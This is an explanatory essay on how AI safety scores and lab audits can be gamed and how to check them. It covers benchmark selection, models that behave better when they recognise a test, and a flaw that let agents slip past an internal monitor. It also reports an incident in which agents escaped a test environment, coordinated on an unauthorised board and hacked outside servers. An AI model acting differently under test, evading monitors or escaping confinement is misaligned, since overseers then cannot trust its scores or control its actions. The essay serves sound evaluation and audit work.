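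To see how much luck could add to a score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was probably chance, but a company allowed to choose would have published the higher score. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, a company that submitted 27 identical copies and kept the best score would gain about 21 points on average.

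The versions a company tests differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the highest scorer is genuine. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097. A second round of votes on the winner would help separate quality from luck, because luck in the first round wouldn't carry over to the second. Singh and colleagues recommend that the organisers publish every score and limit how many private versions a company can test, for example to three at a time.

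Selective submission would be even easier with safety benchmarks, because a lab can run most of them on its own computers without outsiders knowing. It could also run ten benchmarks and report the best three. Outsiders can avoid both problems by choosing the tests themselves and running them on the version that customers use. They may also need to check that they are testing that version. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this by comparing a service's answers with those they had collected earlier from the model it was supposed to offer. The method correctly identified 13 of 14 models.

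### Training close to the test

A lab can raise a score by training a model on the test's own questions or on very similar ones. Singh and colleagues measured this by training models on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. When the Arena's share of the training data rose from zero to 70%, a model's win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena data helped little on other tasks, so most of the gain was specific to the kind of question Arena users ask.

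Training a model on descriptions of safety tests may be enough to raise its safety scores. *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained three families of models on about 106 million tokens of text about seven typical features of tests. The models then scored safer on five safety benchmarks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that they did so even without mentioning a test in their reasoning.

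Research papers and forum posts describe safety tests in detail, and labs train their models on vast amounts of web text that may include these descriptions. A lab could therefore inflate its own scores unintentionally.

### Models that recognise a test

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes mentions that the situation looks like a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it, and changing behaviour because of it. Mentioning it is the easiest of the three to observe, but only the change in behaviour affects the score.

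Evaluation awareness seems to be partly a by-product of making models more capable. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* found that it grew predictably with model size across 15 models. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview on LessWrong, reports that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also mentioned tests more often after ordinary training to improve their abilities.

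The best-known case is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was much more likely than the previous Sonnet to mention that it might be in a test, and Pan argues on the Alignment Forum, a site for safety research, that this made it appear to behave better. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic's researchers found patterns of activity inside the model that were linked to artificial scenarios, and suppressed them. The model then mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more, so its good results had been partly inflated. Even with these patterns suppressed, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

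Results for other models are mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites one study in which awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often, and another in which mentioning a test had little effect on the behaviour of several open models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that when researchers artificially increase or reduce awareness, the size and even the direction of the effect vary between models.

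Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, raises a further problem in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. If a model mentions a test in 20% of its answers, how far can anyone trust the other 80%? Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of test conversations and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *w* of them, its rate of misbehaviour in the rest is

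2% / (1 − w)

That is 2.5% if *w* is 20%, but 20% if *w* is 90%. The share of answers that mention a test gives only a rough minimum for *w*.

That share can also fall for the wrong reason. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic accidentally penalised some of Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7's written reasoning during training. This may have taught the models to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor. If so, they might recognise as many tests as before but mention fewer of them.

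### Looking for caution in the answers

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect test-only caution from a model's answers alone. They told models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible. Depending on the run, this instruction applied to every question, only to the model's weakest subject, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They then looked for patterns that were unlikely under their formula, such as a model getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Jacob and Levitt used the same clue, along with several others, to look for cheating in Chicago's classrooms.

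| Where the model was extra cautious | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Only in its weakest subject | 90% |
| Only when a trigger phrase appeared | 97% |
| On every question | 35% |
| Nowhere (ordinary models) | 10% |

A flag is only a reason to look closer. If one model in 20 were extra cautious in its weakest subject and the rest were ordinary, only about a third of the flagged models would actually be extra cautious.

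The method is weakest in the most important case, when a model recognises a benchmark. Such a model will probably be cautious on every question, so its answers will look like those of a stricter model. Comparing the answers with the same model's earlier results caught 84% of these runs, and combining the two checks caught 94–97% of runs of every kind. But a new version that had become safer would also give different answers from the old one, so the comparison suits a model that is supposed to be unchanged. Outsiders can't use it to tell whether an update made a model safer. The models in the experiment were only following an instruction, and a model trained to evade the checks might be harder to catch.

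### Did the lab train the model to pass?

A safety score can be inflated because the model behaves better when it detects a test, or because the lab trained it to pass. The two are easily confused, but only the lab's conduct can be gaming. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognised a laboratory emissions test, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone at the lab wanting it to.

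The most direct evidence that a lab trained for the test would be test questions, or close copies of them, that the lab added to its training data after the test became known. Saved versions of the model from before and after the addition would show whether the score jumped at that point. If it did, and the model did no better on fresh questions of the same kind, the training had taught it the test. The lab could still have included the questions by accident, because benchmark questions circulate on the web. Evidence of intent might be a plan that sets a target score and lists the test's questions as training material, or a colleague's warning that the team read and ignored.

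How a lab reports a suspiciously good result is weaker evidence, but outsiders can see it. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. The scenarios tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. It recognised so many of them as tests that Anthropic did not trust the results. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* also has a section on what happened when researchers suppressed that model's awareness of being tested. A lab that wanted only a good score would have had little reason to withhold those results or publish that section. But this candour doesn't rule out the possibility that Anthropic's training caused the awareness.

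### Training against a good test

A lab is sometimes right to train a model to do better on a safety test. If a test shows that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, the lab should train it to stop. Much safety training works this way, and a lab that avoided training on anything resembling a test would leave known flaws in place.

Such training can produce real and inflated gains at the same time. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research digest, covers an experiment with deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about safety rules before they act. The method substantially reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, but part of the improvement came from evaluation awareness. As evidence for this kind of effect, a summary of *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that removing a model's awareness that it was being tested made it take more harmful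 actions in secret, and adding that awareness made it take fewer.

A lab can check whether safety training taught the model something general by leaving some scenarios out of it. Suppose the lab has 1,000 dangerous scenarios and trains on 800 of them. Dangerous answers fall from 20% to 2% on those 800, and from 20% to 5% on the other 200. Most of the gain, 15 of the 18 percentage points, carries over to scenarios the model has never seen. But the 200 look as much like tests as the 800 do, so this result doesn't rule out that the model answers more safely only because it recognises them as tests.

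Labs could also train models to behave the same way whether or not they recognise a test. *Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* describes training models to help evaluators form accurate beliefs about the models' behaviour in normal use. In several experiments, this closed 70–100% of the gap between behaviour in tests and in normal use. The method would make scores more trustworthy if it also worked on the largest models, though someone would still have to check that the gap had closed and the model hadn't just become better at hiding it.

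### Unseen and reworded tests

A test that a lab hasn't prepared for can serve as an audit measure. The simplest kind is a set of new questions that the evaluator keeps secret. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks where possible. If a model's score rises from 80% to 95% on the published test but from 78% to 82% on a secret test of the same skill, only about 4 of the 15 points carried over to the secret test.

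Withheld test questions rarely stay secret after their first use, because an evaluator usually has to send them to the lab's own computers. Singh and colleagues point out that companies that host their own models on Chatbot Arena can collect every prompt those models receive. Unless the lab agrees to delete the questions or the evaluator runs the model on separate computers, the evaluator needs new questions each time. The new questions also have to differ enough from the old ones. Anthropic's withheld tests were many variants of three core scenarios, and Haiku 4.5 recognised all three kinds.

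Shorter tests would make it cheaper to keep replacing questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen questions can estimate a model's score on some benchmarks, at 1–3% of the usual cost. But to choose those questions, researchers first have to test many models on the whole set, which exposes the questions.

Rewording a known test takes less work. The evaluator keeps the meaning of each request and changes its phrasing, language or setting. If a model has only learned to refuse particular phrases, its score will drop. The score may also drop because the new wording is harder to understand, so the evaluator needs a comparison, such as a model older than the test. If the older model loses 3 points and the new one loses 15, about 12 points of the new model's score probably depended on the original wording.

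Labs can train a model on thousands of reworded copies of test questions, which software can easily generate, but rewording then stops being an independent check. The training may still be useful, because it can teach the model to refuse a dangerous request however someone phrases it. However, the model may still recognise every version as a test.

### Covert tests of four chatbots

Outsiders can also test a model in normal use, without telling the lab. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, did so in spring 2026 with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most used platforms at the time. It released the results that November in *Artificial Intelligence*. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that GAO randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, an attack with explosives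 or an attack on the electrical grid. GAO consulted experts on whether the answers were viable, and reported the answers without naming which platform gave each one.

All four platforms produced feasible attack plans in less than 12 hours, although their safeguards intervened in every test. The information wasn't new, but GAO found that the platforms could cut the time needed to turn it into a plan from weeks or months to hours.

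One test shows why a per-question score can mislead. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports how one company classified more than 300 of GAO's prompts. By the company's count, a third received harmless answers, a third were refused, and most of the others led the model to suggest something less harmful. A benchmark that scored each answer separately would have rated the model very highly, even though GAO obtained a terror plan from it.

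GAO succeeded in all four attempts, which suggests that a determined user often succeeds. If the chance of success had been below 47% on each platform, GAO would have succeeded every time in less than 5% of such studies. But one scenario per platform is too few to rank the companies, and Anthropic disputed the comparison between models. The results also can't show whether any platform is becoming safer, since GAO hasn't published an earlier round. All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests, a claim that GAO could check by repeating the tests with new scenarios.

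Covert tests also become less reliable once companies learn how they work. Companies now know that GAO asks about explosives and the electrical grid, so they could strengthen their safeguards on those subjects and neglect others. They could also learn to spot accounts that behave like GAO's. Keeping a test secret from the company doesn't stop the model from recognising it, which is one reason UK AISI has been working on more realistic tests. GAO left its prompts out of the report for safety reasons, which also makes it harder for companies to prepare for them. But one company has sorted through more than 300 of the prompts, so GAO can't use them as a secret test of that company again.

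## Evidence from inside the lab

If the companies did better in a second round of GAO's covert tests, their training records and internal messages could help show whether they had fixed a general weakness or only prepared for the subjects GAO tested. Outsiders can see this evidence only if a lab grants access or an employee discloses it.

### Traces of real change

Safety work takes up people's time and gets in the way of other work, so it usually leaves records that nobody made for a rater. A show of safety often leaves a document and little else. An assessor inside a lab could look for these traces:

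| Trace | What to ask for | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A safety finding delayed or changed a launch | The finding, the old and new release dates, and the messages in between | The launch was late anyway, and the lab credited safety |
| Staff, money or computing power moved to safety work | Team lists, budgets and computing logs from before and after | People changed job titles but kept doing the same work |
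| Staff use a safety policy | Case files and response times | The lab resolves easy cases and ignores expensive ones |
| The lab wrote down its decision rule before it had the result | Dated test plans and their edit history | The lab set a limit it knew the model would meet |

Suppose a lab writes on March 1 that it will hold back any model that helps with more than 5% of dangerous requests, and on March 10 its new model helps with 7%. If the lab holds the model back, the rule probably affected the decision, but the rule had little effect if somebody raises the limit to 8% on March 11 and the launch goes ahead.

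A safety review that has never delayed a launch may still be genuine. If a genuine review would delay one release in ten on average, a lab with 20 releases has about a 12% chance of no delays. An assessor could look for smaller effects, such as a feature that the lab removed before launch.

Staff moves are harder to interpret. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes a reorganisation that moved biology and cybersecurity specialists into the teams that build the systems. This could look like a retreat from safety, but the article also gives the case for it, which is that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. The move also puts the specialists closer to the engineering. An assessor could compare how often the specialists' findings changed a model before and after the move, and check whether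 they can still delay a release.

A lab can fake one record fairly easily, but faking several that agree is much harder. In the hypothetical lab with the whistleblower policy, an engineer's report delayed a release for two weeks in August. Her message, the investigator's notes, the logs of the rerun test and the sales team's revised schedule should all fit those dates. To invent the delay afterwards, the lab would need people in several teams to falsify records, and any of them might reveal the deception.

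### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a lab. A high level doesn't mean the lab is safe, since an auditor could be very confident that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can catch | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Usually a few weeks; queries to several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
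| 2. Moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, decision and computing records, interviews across several teams | Sloppiness, cherry-picked test results, policies that staff don't follow | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
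| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

At level 1, the invented lab might pass with a policy it wrote only for the raters, because auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. At level 2, the auditors would ask engineers how they report a danger and look for cases in which someone did. They would also rerun a sample of the lab's own safety tests and check that the model they were given is the one customers use.

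Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small for the largest labs, and expertise and technology are bigger obstacles. In January 2026 they described level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought levels 3 and 4 might become feasible in 2027 if heavy investment began soon. Level 4 borrows from arms control and could suit an agreement between the United States and China, in which each side would have to assume the other might cheat.

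### The first embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outsiders get employee-like access to a lab's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two such assessments.

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The attacks revealed several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. One could make the system misidentify an agent's activity and so fail to monitor it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so testers outside the company would probably have missed it. METR also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours.

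That repair is a good example of an internal trace, because an outsider knew both when the flaw was found and when the company fixed it. The public doesn't have this information for most of the serious findings in the Belfer Center study. But a quick bug fix takes little effort, so it doesn't show that Anthropic would delay a launch for safety. The exercise was also narrow. In its published account, METR doesn't mention testing what happens after the monitor raises an alarm, which matters because the monitor is of little use if nobody reads its alerts.

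METR included the results in a wider report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies gave METR non-public information and let it publish without their approval. However, METR noted that the published version left out some supporting context without marking every omission.

The other assessment followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days working at OpenAI to study how the agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. According to Charnock and colleagues, one of the main things driving the agents was trying to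 understand how the test would score them.

The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI agreed to two more visits so that the investigators could clear up questions and fix limitations in their drafts. The investigators also asked for a fuller set of transcripts. They still couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

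OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR states that, apart from any exceptions it notes in its report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. This statement helps because readers can't judge the redactions themselves, but METR can vouch only for what it saw. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes METR as saying that it took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

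OpenAI has said that it temporarily slowed model development after the incident, and that this set its research back considerably. That would be a greater sacrifice than fixing a bug, and an assessor could check the claimed slowdown against computing logs.

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside assessors with ongoing access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised employee-like access too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving such access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors, but argues that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Before giving two labs equal credit for "embedding"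 assessors, outsiders therefore need to know what the assessors could access, whom they could question and what each lab refused.

### Retesting after a fix

Someone still has to check that a repair worked and keeps working. METR and Anthropic had only tentatively planned a follow-up to the March assessment. Several US states are now creating a role for organisations that could do such checks regularly. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, November 2026) describes them as licensed, independent groups of experts that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. A California law passed in September lets organisations earn that status but doesn't require any lab to use one. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five of them. Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit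 every year from 2028.

Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to the version, uses and conditions that the assessors examined. If a lab updates the model, the assessors should review the finding and test again where needed. They also argue that the amount of testing should depend on the risk, and that some systems don't need outside verification.

The amount of retesting proportionate to a fix would depend on how much the lab changed and how much harm the flaw could do. Assessors might need an afternoon to check one corrected setting in a monitor, but they might have to repeat most of the audit if the lab retrained the model, because retraining can affect behaviour unrelated to the flaw.

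As with published benchmarks, the assessors should try new attacks of the same kind as well as the original one. If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about

3 / n

Sixty failed attempts put the rate below 5%, and 300 put it below 1%. Sixty might be enough for a flaw that makes a chatbot rude, but even a 1% rate could be far too high for a flaw that lets an agent escape monitoring, since a lab's agents may get thousands of chances a day. The formula also assumes that the attempts resemble what a real attacker or agent would try.

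Retesting can show whether a lab has fixed a problem or only announced a fix. It also allows fairer ratings. A lab that lets assessors in will have more known flaws than one that keeps them out, so a rater who counted known flaws would reward secrecy. It would be better to count the serious flaws still open after 90 days, provided that the assessors, not the lab, decide when a flaw is closed.

### What staff can add

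Staff can tell an assessor things that nobody wrote down, such as which safety checks people skip when a deadline is close, or whether managers welcome bad news. Charnock and colleagues think employees may tell on-site assessors about concerns they haven't raised with management. But employees may also censor themselves, or move sensitive conversations to channels the assessors can't see.

Insiders' accounts can be biased in either direction. Employees who own shares can lose money if the lab's reputation suffers, while someone who left after a dispute may want to hurt the lab or justify their own conduct. Some former employees can't speak freely, as the dispute over a former Meta employee's memoir showed. Even an honest, well-placed engineer sees only part of a large lab and may wrongly assume that other teams work the same way.

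Testimony is most useful when it makes a claim an assessor can check, rather than a vague one such as that the company "takes safety seriously". For example, an Anthropic employee told METR that the company's main defence against reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how training scores it, was to make its training environments harder to exploit. Assessors could randomly sample those environments and measure how often a model can still cheat in them. Testimony also deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests, as when an employee with valuable shares in the company reports a failure.

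### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no more specific reasons.

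The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. Korbak said that the reason he heard for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI models monitorable. According to the letter, he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI answered the letter with an internal memo and a public statement.

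Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have broken a rule about sensitive information while doing what he sincerely believed was his job. OpenAI may have had a legitimate rule but enforced it more strictly because the information was embarrassing. Each side also has an obvious interest in having its own version believed.

To decide between the two explanations, an outsider would need the text of the policy, the messages that OpenAI objected to, and METR's account of what it received. The most revealing evidence might be how OpenAI treated other employees who mishandled equally sensitive information for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI's explanation would look much stronger if those employees also lost their jobs, and the researchers' explanation would if they got a warning.

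The timing doesn't settle the question either. METR had published its report about six weeks before the dispute became public, so the dismissals can't have been meant to stop that report. OpenAI also signed a new agreement with METR in November, which counts against the idea that it wanted to get rid of METR, but it could still have wanted more control over what METR hears.

The dispute affects how far outsiders can rely on interviews at OpenAI. The three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. This could happen even if OpenAI was in the right, because other employees don't know exactly what the three did wrong and may avoid anything similar. Until OpenAI makes clear what staff may tell assessors, an interview in which nobody mentions a problem is weaker evidence than it was before. The company could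 reduce the damage by publishing those rules and letting assessors talk to staff without a manager present.

### Choosing, paying and editing the assessor

Labs that invite assessors can choose the people, the timing and the subject. Charnock and colleagues point out that a lab may be keener to arrange a one-off review when it expects a good result. Paying assessors adds to the problem, but even an unpaid assessor such as METR has some reason to be gentle, because it needs the lab's permission to come back.

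Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over what assessors publish, out of concern that findings could reveal trade secrets. The concern is reasonable, and a detailed account of a security flaw could also help an attacker. But readers who can't see the reasons for a verdict have to take it on trust. Amodei has proposed letting labs redact material for reasons of security, legal privilege, commercial sensitivity or other parties' confidentiality, but not because it is unfavourable. Commercial sensitivity is a very broad exception, since almost any serious flaw could drive customers away.

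Charnock and colleagues discuss the option of an exit clause, which would let a lab block publication of a review's findings as long as the review's purpose and dates become public. If labs used it whenever a review went badly, every published report would be favourable. Readers would then learn more from the number of reviews without a published report than from the reports themselves.

Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an accurate audit can give a misleading picture of the company. The auditors may examine a well-behaved public model while staff use a riskier one internally. The lab may loosen a filter a week after the auditors leave. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, and a product may be well defended while the underlying model weights are poorly guarded. These can all be honest mistakes. But once customers and regulators reward labs for passing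 an audit, a pass becomes an indicator that labs can game, and a lab that wants an easy pass can offer its best-behaved system for inspection.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that assessors try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. A claim such as "our monitors cover every internal agent" gives them something definite to disprove. This approach could also encourage labs to make fewer and vaguer claims, so assessors would need the power to add their own questions. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a lab's decisions.

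More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators' independence. They want evaluators to have full editorial control, and labs to use several organisations and let them disclose where they disagree. They also say no lab should own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. Anthropic also says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company. One of them is Accenture, a large consulting firm, so whether it meets the Forum's condition on other business depends on what else it does for Anthropic. Even when pay doesn't depend on findings, a lab can still decline to rehire a harsh evaluator.

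Selecting decisions for review at random makes it harder for a lab to show only its best work. Suppose a lab made 400 safety decisions last year and skipped a required test in 20 of them. If assessors pick 30 decisions at random, they have about an 80% chance of finding at least one of the 20. The assessors may well find none if the lab chooses which 30 they see.

Unannounced requests give a lab less time to tidy its records or coach its staff. Nuclear and food inspectors already make surprise visits. At an AI lab, a surprise visit by a new team would be awkward because the lab has to vet people and set up secure computers. Assessors who already have desks and laptops there could ask for yesterday's alerts. But assessors who stay a long time may become friendly with the people they are assessing. Charnock et al. suggest rotating assessors or having colleagues based elsewhere review their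 findings. If a lab refuses a request without a good reason, Brundage et al. want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the lab to pay for level 3 audits. Like Charnock and colleagues, they support many of their proposals with examples from finance, nuclear power and other industries. The examples show that such safeguards are practical, but not how much more these safeguards would catch at an AI lab.

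The best evidence that independence matters comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to wrongly report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

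The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each safeguard contributed. There are also far fewer qualified assessors to assign to AI labs, and no instrument can measure a lab's safety the way one can measure emissions from a chimney. But a second team could repeat a random sample of the first team's checks without seeing the original results. If the second team kept finding flaws that the first had missed, outsiders would have reason to doubt the first team's favourable verdicts.
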